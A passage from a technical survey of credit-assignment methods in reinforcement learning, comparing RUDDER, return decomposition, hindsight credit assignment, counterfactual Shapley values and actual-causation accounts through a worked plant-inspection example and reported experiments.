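Now suppose a crack appears at step 60 in every plant that is going to explode, and in no other. If the agent skipped the inspection and the crack appears, the network's prediction falls from −20 to −100. Step 60 receives −80, which leaves nothing for the explosion. The agent's action at step 60 had no effect on the outcome, yet it gets four times as much blame as the skipped inspection.

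The reason is that a difference between action values has two parts:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big] + A(s_t,a_t)$$

The bracketed term is the surprise in the state the environment produced, and $A(s_t,a_t)$ is the advantage of the action the agent then took. At step 60, the surprise is −80 and the advantage is zero, but RUDDER credits the step with their sum, −80. Subtracting the surprise would leave −9 at step 0 and zero at step 60, though this requires a critic that already estimates the state values accurately.

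Over many runs, the error disappears, as it did with a perfect critic, because step 60 receives +20 in the runs where the agent skips and no crack appears. In cracked plants, every action available at step 60 receives the same −80, which cancels when the agent compares those actions. But someone investigating a single explosion would find the largest penalty at step 60, when the damage became visible. The imbalance is greater for rarer harms. If both explosion probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the skipped inspection would receive −0.02 and step 60 would receive −99.98, about 5,000 times as much.

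### Explaining away

The network may not use the skipped inspection itself to predict the return, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Every later state in the inspection example records whether the agent inspected, so a network given the whole episode can predict the return from the last state alone. A method that assigns credit according to which inputs the prediction relied on would then assign the −20 to the last step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. It is common because the standard theory requires the expected final reward to depend only on the last state and action, so the last state has to store the effects of everything the agent did earlier.

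The remedy is to feed the network the differences between consecutive steps. The record that the agent did not inspect appears once and then stays the same, so its later differences are all zero. The network can predict the harm only by detecting the original change and storing it.

They assume that the differences are statistically independent. The crack breaks this assumption because it is a new change that is ten times as likely after skipping the inspection as after doing it. A network trained only on its final prediction could base that prediction on the crack alone, predicting −100 if it appears and zero if it doesn't. Its final prediction would always be correct, but skipping the inspection would receive nothing and step 60 would receive the full −100.

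To avoid this, the network also has to predict the return at earlier steps, when there is no crack yet and the skipped inspection is the best available sign of danger. RUDDER trains these early predictions too but gives later ones more weight. The version of RUDDER in Selvakumar's *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives full weight to the error in the final prediction and half weight to the average error over all steps. The early predictions therefore get a weaker training signal, even though they matter most for assigning blame to an early cause.

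### Many divisions have the same total

Keeping the total unchanged is a weak requirement. Here are five ways to divide the −100 in a run where the agent skips the inspection and the plant explodes:

| Division | Skipping | Each routine step | After the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| RUDDER | −20 | 0 | −80 |
| RUDDER with the remainder spread evenly | −20.79 | −0.79 | 0 |
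| Equal shares | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Praise for skipping | +1,000 | 0 | −1,100 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues used the third division in some experiments. The last division adds reward for skipping and subtracts it at the end. If it is applied to every run, it leaves the best policy unchanged, because the agent's total reward still depends only on whether the plant explodes. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines a redistribution that delays every reward by a fixed number of steps. The first theorem covers this redistribution too, although the delay makes blame harder to trace.

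There are infinitely many ways to divide an outcome among steps without changing the total. Any number $\Phi_t$ can serve as the potential of step $t$, as long as the potential is zero at the start and the end. Adding $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$ to each step's reward then leaves the total unchanged, because the additions cancel over the episode. This technique, potential-based reward shaping, is older than RUDDER and is a special case of redistribution. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies it to conversations, rewarding a turn that raises the potential and giving the final turn whatever remains. Any potential would preserve the total, so preserving it is no evidence that the potential measures a turn's real contribution.

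Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem of dividing an episode's total reward among its steps ill-posed, because each episode has many steps but only one total. A model can fit the totals well and still divide them in a way that hardly helps the agent learn.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues reply that learning works with any division but is much faster when the division is close to the optimum, as it was in their tests on small artificial tasks. The expected reward still to come measures how far a division is from the optimum. If every step gets an equal share, skipping receives an average of −0.2 at step 0 and the other −19.8 over the next hundred steps, so almost all the harm is still delayed.

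This reply answers only part of the criticism. By the third theorem, an optimal division gives the right average blame. But nobody can compute how far a division is from optimal without knowing the action values, and fast learning is only indirect evidence that it is close. Testing the network's early predictions on new runs is more informative. If a fifth of the new runs that begin with skipping end in an explosion, a prediction of −20 is right.

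Even accurate predictions can lead to blaming the wrong action if the network's input omits something that influenced both the action and the outcome, such as a warning lamp that prompts the agent to inspect. Selvakumar therefore calls RUDDER's solution statistical because it approximates the causal structure without identifying it.

### Methods that look for a hidden reward at each step

Several other methods narrow the choice by assuming that each state-action pair has a fixed reward and that the agent receives only the sum. This assumption suits a task such as running as far as possible, where every stride adds distance.

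Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimate the hidden rewards by least squares, choosing the values whose sums best match the observed totals, with a small penalty on large values. They prove that the agent's cumulative shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. They point out that one total is generally not enough to reconstruct the individual rewards behind it.

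Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, spread each episode's return uniformly over its steps. They reward each state-action pair with the average return of all the episodes that contained it, and call this approach "non-committal" because it requires no assumption about which steps mattered.

Ren and colleagues combine the two approaches in randomized return decomposition. They train a model to predict the total from a random sample of $K$ steps, scaled up to the full episode. They prove that this amounts to least squares plus a penalty on differences between the steps' rewards within an episode. If $K$ covers the whole episode, the penalty vanishes and the method becomes least squares. At $K = 1$ it becomes uniform redistribution, with each average return divided by the number of steps.

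The inspection example shows what the penalty does. Suppose that the routine states show only the step number and that the methods have unlimited data. They would then assign these rewards:

| Method | Skipping | Inspecting | Each routine step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER with perfect predictions | −20 | −2 | 0 |
| Least squares | −9.05 | +8.95 | −0.11 |
| Randomized decomposition, K = 10 | −1.00 | +0.78 | −0.11 |
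| Uniform redistribution, divided by 101 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

Both choices lead to the same routine states, so least squares can attribute the difference in totals only to the choice itself. Its estimates come close to the true advantages of −9 and +9, whereas a critic with the same limited input and λ = 0 would learn nothing about the choice. The penalty in randomized decomposition shrinks the gap between the choices from 18 points to 1.8, and uniform redistribution shrinks it to 0.18. Ren and colleagues found the penalty crucial to their results in simulated robot tasks. The penalty suits tasks where many steps contribute a little, but it makes a single early cause harder to find.

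If the routine states do record the choice, the last three methods all assign −0.20 to skipping and to every routine step after it. Those 101 state-action pairs always occur together, so the totals can't reveal which of them mattered. Assigning −20 to skipping and zero to the rest would fit the totals equally well, but randomized decomposition with $K = 10$ would add a penalty of 3,640 to that answer and none to equal shares.

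In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) think that RUDDER was designed with too little attention to how it divides the return, and that the step-by-step methods ignore the order of events. They cut each episode in two at a random point and train a network to value the two parts so that their values add up to the total. A step's reward is how much it changes the value of the part before the cut, averaged over the ways the agent might have reached the state where it takes that step. They prove that the resulting action values differ from the true ones by approximately an amount that depends only on the state, so comparisons between actions in the same state remain nearly correct.

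That proof covers the action values, which include future rewards, so blame can still be assigned to the wrong step. In the plant, the network could assign zero to every opening part and −20 to every closing part that follows a skip, because the closing part contains the record of the choice. All the totals would be right, but the last step would receive the entire −20.

In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang et al. (2023) address the ambiguity with GRD, a method based on a causal model. They prove that the hidden reward at each step and the causal structure behind it are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely if the model's assumptions hold. However, the hidden reward need not reveal the early cause. In the plant, the true reward is zero until the explosion, so a method that recovered it perfectly would return the original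 late penalty. A critic would still have to propagate the blame back a hundred steps.

Adding up separate rewards also fails when a harm depends on a combination of actions. In a variant of the earlier plant example, either of two inspections is still enough, but the agent skips each one half the time. If later states do not record the choices, the best additive fit assigns a 9-point penalty to every skipped inspection, even in runs where the agent did the other one and the risk did not rise. Lin and colleagues' method has the same problem when the cut falls between the two inspections. Synthetic returns, a method that Raposo and colleagues published in 2021, credits earlier states for what they add to the prediction of a later reward. Ren and colleagues note that this method also assumes a sum.

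### Methods that use memory or outside knowledge

When an agent recalls a specific past moment, temporal value transport credits the actions the agent took then, using a learned value as an artificial reward. The method can pass over any number of irrelevant steps, but only if the agent recalls the moment that mattered. If every state in the plant already records the choice, the agent has no need to recall step 0, and its decision to skip may get no blame. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the method is not guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

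Some newer methods use knowledge that the totals do not contain. *Latent Reward* (2024) uses a language model's general knowledge of a task to define several measures of performance, and builds each step's reward from them. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to events named in a graph of explanations. An event that explains a harm may have an explanation of its own, so blame for an explosion could move first to the crack and then to the skipped inspection. The total stays the same whether or not the explanations are correct.

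Selvakumar tests directly which parts of the state the agent controls. In small tasks where the agent observes the full state, the method counts how often each part changes after each action. If a part changes significantly more often after one action than after another, the method treats it as controlled by the agent. Only decisions that change a controlled part receive credit, based on the average return that followed them. In the plant, the inspection record would count as controlled. The crack would not, because it appears equally often whatever the agent does just before it, so step 60 would get no blame. But the test detects only immediate changes. If the state held no record of the inspection and the crack were the first visible effect of skipping it, the method would not connect the crack to the skipped inspection.

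*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sepp Hochreiter worked on both methods. RREDCoT cuts the reasoning into segments and uses the model itself in place of the LSTM. After each segment, it computes the probabilities the model assigns to a known correct answer and a reference solution. The segment's share depends on how much those probabilities changed.

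When a model only writes text, the next state is fixed once it has written a segment, so any change in the expected outcome comes from the model's own text. The crack problem therefore does not arise here in the same form. This does not hold for an agent that also uses websites or other tools, because those can respond unpredictably.

The method needs a known solution, or at least a hint of one, which an investigator of a harm may not have. It also doesn't count correct solutions that differ from the reference, so it tends to underestimate how well the reasoning is going. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be meaningless for a problem with several very different solutions. They also tested a version that uses the model's own answer instead of a reference, but that version makes every segment's share positive, so a segment that made a correct answer less likely still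 receives credit whenever the final answer is right.

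## What theory says about reasoning back from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment starts from an outcome and estimates how likely it is, given that outcome, that the agent took each earlier action. If knowing about an explosion makes it more likely that the agent skipped the inspection, skipping it gets some of the blame. An action whose probability doesn't change gets none, even if it came right before the explosion.

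### Deriving the weight from Bayes' rule

Harutyunyan and colleagues define the hindsight distribution $h(a \mid s, u)$ as the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached outcome $u$. Bayes' rule relates it to the policy:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s,a)}{P(u \mid s)}$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome after this action divided by its probability under the agent's usual behaviour. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

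In the state-conditional form of the method, the outcome is the state $s_{t+k}$ that the agent reaches $k$ steps later, and the ratio serves as a weight on the reward received there:

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r_\pi(s) + E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1} \Big(\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)\gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward of the action and $r_\pi(s)$ is its average over the policy's actions. The expectation covers all runs from state $s$, including those in which the agent took another action. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the full expression equals the ordinary advantage if the hindsight distribution is correct.

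In the inspection example, we can treat the outcome for now as only whether the plant exploded. In 10% of runs the agent skips the inspection and the plant explodes, and in 1% the agent inspects and the plant still explodes. Given an explosion, the probability that the agent skipped is 10/11, so the ratio is 0.909/0.5 = 1.82. Each explosion contributes (1.82 − 1) × (−100) = −82 to skipping and +82 to inspecting. Explosions happen in 11% of runs, so the averages over all runs are −9 and +9, which are the correct advantages.

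Knowing that an explosion happened doesn't change the probability that the agent took any particular routine action, so the hindsight ratio for these actions is 1 and they get no blame in any run. This is also true when a crack appears at step 60 or a gauge turns red at step 99. A perfect critic and RUDDER both assign −80 to that moment, but the hindsight ratio gives it no blame because no action taken then made the explosion more likely.

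The method counts 82 points against skipping after every explosion, even the one in 11 in which the agent had inspected, so the −82 is not a judgment about any particular run. Every explosion therefore updates the values of both actions, which Schubert expects to make learning more efficient. The figure also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the plant earned +100 for surviving and 0 for exploding, skipping would get no blame in runs that explode and −10.1 in every run that doesn't, but the average would still be −9.

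### Conditioning on the return

The return-conditional form uses the whole return $G$ as the outcome. This may be easier to learn, because the model has to interpret one number instead of a full state. The ratio is now upside down, and the average covers only runs that begin with the action in question:

$$A(s,a) = E\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\Big)G \;\Big|\; s, a\Big]$$

If the agent skips and the plant explodes, skipping gets (1 − 0.55) × (−100) = −45. This happens in a fifth of the runs that begin with skipping, so the average is again −9. If the agent inspects and the plant explodes anyway, inspecting gets (1 − 5.5) × (−100) = +450, which happens in 2% of the runs that begin with inspecting. The average of +9 is correct, but it comes entirely from rare runs in which inspecting gets a large positive credit even though the plant exploded. If inspecting cut the risk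 to 0.0002, it would get a credit of about +50,000 once in every 5,000 inspections.

The formula fails altogether if inspecting prevents every explosion. Its proof assumes the agent could have taken the action whatever the return was, but an explosion would now mean the agent had not inspected. The formula would give inspecting zero instead of +10, and the average push against skipping would be half as large as it should be. The state-conditional form avoids this because it only requires that the agent sometimes takes the action.

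*Hindsight-DICE* tackles the instability of the upside-down ratio. Its experiments found that the ratio swings widely during training if a program estimates $h$ and then divides by it. Capping the ratio at 1 steadies it, but in the plant a cap would cut the 5.5 to 1 and remove all the praise for inspecting. *Hindsight-DICE* instead trains a network $\phi$, whose output has a fixed upper bound, on an objective with this solution:

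$$\phi^*(s,a,z) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\chi(z \mid s)\,h(a \mid s,z)}$$

Here $\chi(z \mid s)$ is a separate prediction of how likely each return $z$ is. Multiplying $\phi^*$ by $\chi$ gives the ratio, so the program never divides by a tiny estimated probability. The bound can still cut off ratios that really are large, but its exact value made little difference in the tests.

### When the state records the action

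In the state-conditional form, the later state may record more than whether the plant exploded. Here it includes the choice made at step 0, so the hindsight probability of skipping is 1 in every run in which the agent skipped. The ratio is then 2, and skipping gets −100 if the plant explodes. In the rare run in which the agent inspected and the plant still exploded, inspecting gets the −100. The averages remain −9 and +9, but the individual estimates are noisier.

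The result changes if the state also contains a log of the routine actions, each chosen by a coin flip between two equivalent settings. Every logged action then has a hindsight probability of 1 and a ratio of 2, so the method blames it for the full −100. In this case the method reduces to REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method that credits every action with the whole return that follows it.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that a slightly simplified version of hindsight credit assignment is identical to REINFORCE whenever each sequence of actions leads deterministically to a different state. Many environments nearly meet this condition, because images and sensor readings usually preserve some trace of what the agent did. An agent needs a detailed state to act well, but the same detail makes almost every earlier action look necessary for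 reaching exactly that state.

### Conditioning on the reward

Meulemans and colleagues therefore ask how much an action contributed to the reward, whatever state the agent was in when it arrived. They call their method Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA, and define the contribution of an action to a rewarding outcome $u$ as

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The outcome $u$ can be the reward itself or a description of whatever produced it. The resulting policy updates are provably correct on average as long as $u$ is fully predictive, meaning that once $u$ is known, the earlier state and action add no information about the reward.

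Another theorem covers problems in which only the final state carries a reward and the agent is learning only its first choice. The less $u$ reveals about earlier actions, the lower the variance of the update. The variance is lowest when $u$ is the reward alone, and it never exceeds that of REINFORCE. In the inspection example, with one adjustable score per action, conditioning on the reward cuts the variance of the push against skipping from 255 to 164. If the state logs the routine steps, the saving at those steps is larger, because each logged action would add its own noise, with a variance of 275, and conditioning on the reward removes this noise at every routine step except the last.

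A reward can also carry too little information. Suppose a power cut also gives a reward of −100, is as common as an explosion, and has nothing to do with inspections. A model given only the reward can't distinguish the two events. It assigns −41 to skipping after either one, so half the blame for skipping comes from power cuts. The average is still −9. Meulemans and colleagues offer a version that avoids this by using learned features of the rewarding object instead of the number.

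The opposite problem arises if every state has its own reward value, for instance because the penalty equals the exact repair bill. The reward may then identify the earlier actions as precisely as the state did. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as noisy, so that several states could have produced the same value.

### The last action before the explosion

When a reward arrives at the same step as an action, COCOA credits the whole reward to that action, as REINFORCE does. This avoids the need to learn a model of immediate rewards, which hindsight credit assignment originally used. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a flaw. In the plant, the −100 arrives at the last step, so COCOA assigns all of it to the last routine action, which gets more blame than the skipped inspection.

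Their correction, called R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well. The sum now starts at $k = 0$:

$$Q(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, r_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, r_{t+k}\Big]$$

The last routine action has a ratio of 1, so its blame disappears. For one run in which the agent skips and the plant explodes, with every routine action a coin flip between equivalent settings, the methods compare as follows:

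| Method | Skipping | Each earlier routine action | Last routine action |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| State-conditional, state records only the first choice | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Return-conditional | −45 | 0 | 0 |
| COCOA | −82 | 0 | −100 |
| R-HCA | −82 | 0 | 0 |

Over many runs, all five push against skipping by an average of 4.5 and have no average effect on any routine action, but an agent needs more runs to learn from the noisier ones.

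Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems, or in longer problems where the only reward comes at the end. This is because R-HCA averages COCOA's update over all the actions that might have led to the observed reward, which removes the randomness of which action the agent took. R-HCA's advantage is greater when random rewards arrive throughout a run. For example, if every routine step gave a random reward of +10 or −10, COCOA would credit each reward to the action taken at that step, while R-HCA would not credit it to any action.

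The guarantee doesn't extend to every problem. In a counterexample by Ramesh and colleagues, three actions each bring an immediate reward of 1 and then a reward of −5 or −15. R-HCA correctly gives no action any credit for the constant 1. COCOA credits it to the action taken, which adds noise, but this noise happens to offset part of the noise from the later reward. As a result, COCOA has a variance of 36.2, compared with 44.4 for R-HCA. All these proofs also assume a perfect hindsight model.

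### Why hindsight models go stale

A hindsight model learns from past runs to predict which action the agent took, given the state and what happened later. The correct prediction depends on how the agent tends to act, so it changes as the agent learns.

Suppose a model learned that the probability of a skipped inspection, given an explosion, is 0.909 while the agent was skipping half its inspections. The agent now skips 99% of them, so the correct probability is 0.999. Dividing the old model's probabilities by the agent's current ones gives 0.909/0.99 = 0.92 for skipping and 0.091/0.01 = 9.1 for inspecting. Each explosion therefore counts slightly in favour of skipping and heavily against inspecting. The estimated action values are −18 for skipping and −180 for inspecting, which wrongly makes inspecting look worse, since the true values are −20 and −2.

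For this reason, as Ramesh and colleagues explain, researchers cannot rely on stored older runs and usually train hindsight models only on the latest ones. This is a serious handicap when harms are rare. If both explosion probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the agent would see one explosion in about 9,000 runs, and its policy might change a lot between explosions.

One remedy is a policy prior, which gives the model the current policy's probabilities so that it only has to learn how the outcome changes them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this extra input leaves the correct answer unchanged. Ramesh and colleagues build the prior into the model's output:

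$$\hat h(a \mid s,u) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g\, f(s,u) + (1-g)\log \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, $f$ is the network's own prediction, and $g$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. Both also take the delay $k$ as an input. When $g$ is 0, the model returns the current policy, so every ratio is 1 and no action gets any blame. A model that has learned nothing about an outcome can therefore add little error.

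Bayes' rule shows why a correction to the policy stays accurate for longer than a fixed probability as the policy changes. An explosion makes the odds that the agent skipped the inspection ten times higher, however often it skips at step 0. For an agent that skips 99% of the time, the odds rise from 99 to 990, which gives the correct probability of 0.999. But the factor of ten would change if the agent learned to make up for a skipped inspection later, so the model still needs retraining. *Hindsight-DICE* has the same problem because it also learns its ratio from the current policy's runs.

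### Separating the choice from the luck

Despite its name, COCOA doesn't ask what would have happened in one particular run. Its coefficients compare how often different actions lead to a reward, and Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter counterfactual would keep all outside influences as they were in that run. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, comes closer to this by changing what the return is compared with. Instead of the ordinary state value, it subtracts a value that also takes account of hindsight information $\Phi$:

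$$\hat A_t = G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$$

Mesnard and colleagues prove that if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action given the state, then the policy update stays correct on average and the average squared size of $\hat A_t$ is no larger than with the ordinary value.

Suppose that out of every 100 plants, 80 are sound, 18 have a fault that an inspection would find and fix, and 2 have a flaw that no inspection would find. The faulty plants explode if the agent skips the inspection, and the flawed ones always explode. Sensor readings later in the run show which kind of plant it was. The agent's choice doesn't affect this, so the method can use the kind of plant as $\Phi$. The agent skips half the time, so the values are 0 for sound plants, −50 for faulty ones and −100 for flawed ones. For every 100 plants where the agent skips, 20 explode. The method assigns skipping −50 in the 18 faulty plants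 and 0 in the 2 flawed ones, while the ordinary comparison would assign it −89 in all 20.

At a routine step, $\Phi$ may include the explosion itself, since routine actions don't affect whether it happens. The value is then −100, the same as the return, so the routine actions get no blame. At step 0, including the explosion would break the independence condition, because explosions are ten times as likely after skipping. The value would again equal the return, and skipping would get no blame either. Mesnard and colleagues give a more general formula that corrects for this dependence by multiplying the value by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s, \Phi)$. For skipping, that factor is 0.55 and the blame becomes −100 + 55 = −45, as in the return-conditional form.

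In practice, either a designer chooses a suitable $\Phi$ from knowledge of the task, or a network learns to extract information that predicts the return without revealing the action. Either way, the run must contain that information. If no reading distinguished faulty plants from flawed ones, the method would assign skipping the same blame in both.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

Li and colleagues measure credit by altering the run that occurred. For any set $Z$ of its actions, they define

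$$f(Z) = G - E[G^{Z}]$$

where $G$ is the observed return and $G^{Z}$ is the return after replacing the actions in $Z$ with draws from a baseline policy. They divide the credit among the $T$ actions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

This amounts to replacing the actions one at a time in a random order, recording how much $f$ changes when action $t$ is replaced, and averaging that change over all orders. The credits add up to the difference between the observed return and the expected return with every action replaced.

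In the inspection example, suppose the baseline is the agent's own policy and there is only one possible routine action. If the agent skipped and the plant exploded, the replacement at step 0 is another skip half the time, which leaves the return at −100, and an inspection the other half, with an expected return of −2. The average is −51, so skipping gets −49 and the routine steps get zero. If the agent skipped and nothing happened, skipping gets +1. The credit for skipping again averages −9 over all runs that begin with a skip.

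A run of 101 actions has more than $10^{30}$ possible sets $Z$, so Li and colleagues sample them and use each simulated rerun to update the credit of every action. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state in the run.

### What data can identify

The averages show that skipping the inspection caused at least 18 of every 20 explosions at plants that skipped it. Skipping caused all 20 if the 2% of plants that explode after an inspection explode only because the inspection damaged them. No plant can be both inspected and not inspected, so without further information about the individual plants, even perfect data only show that skipping caused between 90% and 100% of these explosions.

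Li and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that random events are independent across different combinations of state and action, so the simulator draws new random events once the altered run departs from the original. After the counterfactual inspection, an explosion has a 2% chance even if the original run ended in one, so skipping the inspection caused 98% of the explosions. Li and colleagues point out that any decision problem can be represented this way without changing its best policy. That justifies the assumption for learning, but the 98% comes from the assumption, not from the data.

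The same assumption can put blame on the moment when the harm became visible. Suppose the agent skipped, chose its last routine action by flipping a coin between two equivalent settings, and the plant exploded. If the replacement is the other setting, the state and action no longer match the original run, so the simulator redraws whether the plant explodes, and four times out of five it doesn't. The method then puts −30 on the last setting and −39 on skipping. The −30 cancels over many runs, but it would mislead someone investigating this one. If a single random draw decided the explosion under both settings, the last action would get zero. Li and colleagues use a shared draw of this kind in one of their examples, a coin flip whose result is the same whatever the agent does.

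### Two errors, each sufficient

Suppose an agent closes a relief valve at step 10 and overfills a tank at step 20, and the plant explodes at step 100. Either error alone would have made the explosion certain, and with neither error the plant would have been safe.

A natural way to test whether an error caused a harm is to remove the error, keep everything else the same, and see whether the harm still happens. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this test for teams of agents, crediting each agent with the team's reward minus the reward the team would have got without that agent. By this test, neither error is to blame here, because either the closed valve or the overfilled tank would have destroyed the plant on its own.

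A perfect critic gives a different result if its input records whether the valve is closed. Once the valve is closed, the explosion is certain, so the critic assigns the blame to closing the valve and gives overfilling the tank an advantage of zero. If the agent had overfilled the tank first, the critic would have assigned all the blame to the overfilling.

Shapley values divide the blame equally between the two errors. Suppose the baseline is a careful agent that makes neither error. Replacing either error first changes nothing, and then replacing the other raises the return from −100 to 0. Each error is replaced second in half the orders, so each gets −50. The total blame depends on the baseline. If the baseline makes each error half the time, its expected return is −75, so only 25 points are left to divide and each error gets −12.5.

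Averaging over orders can also give a cause zero credit. Suppose a plant is safe only when exactly one of two valves is open. The agent opens both, and the plant explodes. The baseline would have left both closed, which also causes an explosion. Closing either valve would have saved the plant. But replacing a given valve's action has an effect of −100 if it is replaced first and +100 if it is replaced second, so both actions get zero credit. This contradicts Li and colleagues' requirement that any action that caused the outcome should get nonzero credit. In their proof, they assume that one nonzero term makes the average nonzero, but the terms can cancel.

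### Actual causation and responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied cases like the two errors. Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) defines a cause as a minimal set of facts such that changing them, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome. By this definition the two errors together caused the explosion, and each error alone is only part of the cause.

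In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern had earlier proposed a degree of responsibility of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action in question. For the closed valve, $k$ is 1, because the agent would first have had to leave the tank alone. Each error therefore has a responsibility of one half, the same as its Shapley value. The two measures differ if the agent makes three errors and any two are enough for an explosion. Each error then has a responsibility of one half but a Shapley share of one third. Shapley shares always divide a fixed total, whereas degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1.

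Halpern's definition and Shapley values also disagree about causes when one error acts before the other can. Suppose that the closed valve bursts a pipe and destroys the plant at step 50, and that the overfilled tank would have destroyed it at step 100. Most people would say that only the closed valve caused the explosion. Halpern's definition agrees because it allows us to hold fixed the fact that the tank never burst. Opening the valve would then have saved the plant, but not overfilling the tank would not have. Shapley values still assign −50 to each error because they depend only on returns, and the return is −100 whichever error destroys the plant.

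Li and colleagues note that the major definitions of actual causation all require that changing the action would change the outcome in some context. Overfilling the tank passes this test because it would have made a difference if the valve had been open. But passing the test is not enough to establish causation, and Halpern's definition also depends on how the harm came about. To apply Halpern's definition, an investigator needs a record of events such as the burst pipe as well as the final return.

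Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic extended this work to sequences of decisions by several agents in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022). They found that some well-known definitions pick out counterintuitive causes in this setting, and proposed one that explicitly accounts for how agents' actions depend on one another.

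## Controlled experiments in which the responsible action is known

Most of the proofs so far assume a perfect critic, return predictor or hindsight model. Experiments show what happens when an agent has to learn these from its own runs. Researchers usually build a small task like the inspection example, in which one or a few early actions determine a late outcome, then vary the delay, the random rewards along the way, or what the agent can observe.

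Most researchers count the episodes an agent needs to solve the task or plot its average return. Some track how likely the agent is to take the right action at the critical step, which shows whether it has learned what to do there. Few compare the credit a method assigns with the known answer, although only that comparison shows directly which actions the method assigns blame to.

### Learning time against delay

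Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three main artificial tasks, all small enough to store the learned values in a table.

In the first task, the agent starts a set number of squares from a time bomb on a 31×31 grid, and that distance sets the delay. An agent that reaches the bomb has a 50% chance of defusing it, which earns a large reward at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb incurs a small penalty and each step away earns a small reward, so the immediate rewards favour running away, even though heading for the bomb gives a higher return on average. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that, at every delay, RUDDER reached 90% of the best possible return in fewer episodes than Q-learning with eligibility traces, Monte Carlo learning or Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many continuations. But it is unclear how much of this lead came from learning where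 the reward belonged, because the main text describes a learned network for all three tasks, whereas the appendix states that RUDDER used the optimal redistribution on this one.

The second task, called The Choice, is closest to the inspection example. The first action sends the agent into one of two groups of states, where it stays until the end, and one of the two choices earns a bonus. Later actions have no effect. Random events along the way raise or lower the total, but they cancel out on average, and the agent receives the whole total at the end. An agent solves the task when it makes the right first choice as often as its exploration rate allows, so the score does measure behaviour at the responsible step. The average number of episodes over 100 trials was:

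| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

These numbers almost certainly belong to The Choice, although the original caption labels them as results for the grid with the bomb. The table appears in the section on The Choice and compares exactly the three methods listed there, without tree search.

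These results show a large gap between RUDDER and Q-learning, but not the exponential growth with delay that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. If learning time grew exponentially, every five extra steps of delay would multiply it by the same factor. For Q-learning the factor falls steadily, from 1.74 between delays of 10 and 15 to 1.25 between delays of 30 and 35. This fits the earlier point that learning need not be exponentially slow when the agent keeps returning to the same few states.

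In the third task, Trace-Back, only the first two of 20 moves matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other opening gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes at delays of both 6 and 20. Over the same range, Q-learning with traces went from 14,720 episodes to 186,874, roughly in proportion to the square of the delay, and the best reward-shaping method went from 4,036 to 35,852. The reward-shaping methods took their potentials from RUDDER's network but kept the late reward, so the comparison suggests that hints about the outcome help less than moving the reward itself earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo learning out of this test because it does not pass information back from state to state, though they acknowledge that it can solve the task very quickly.

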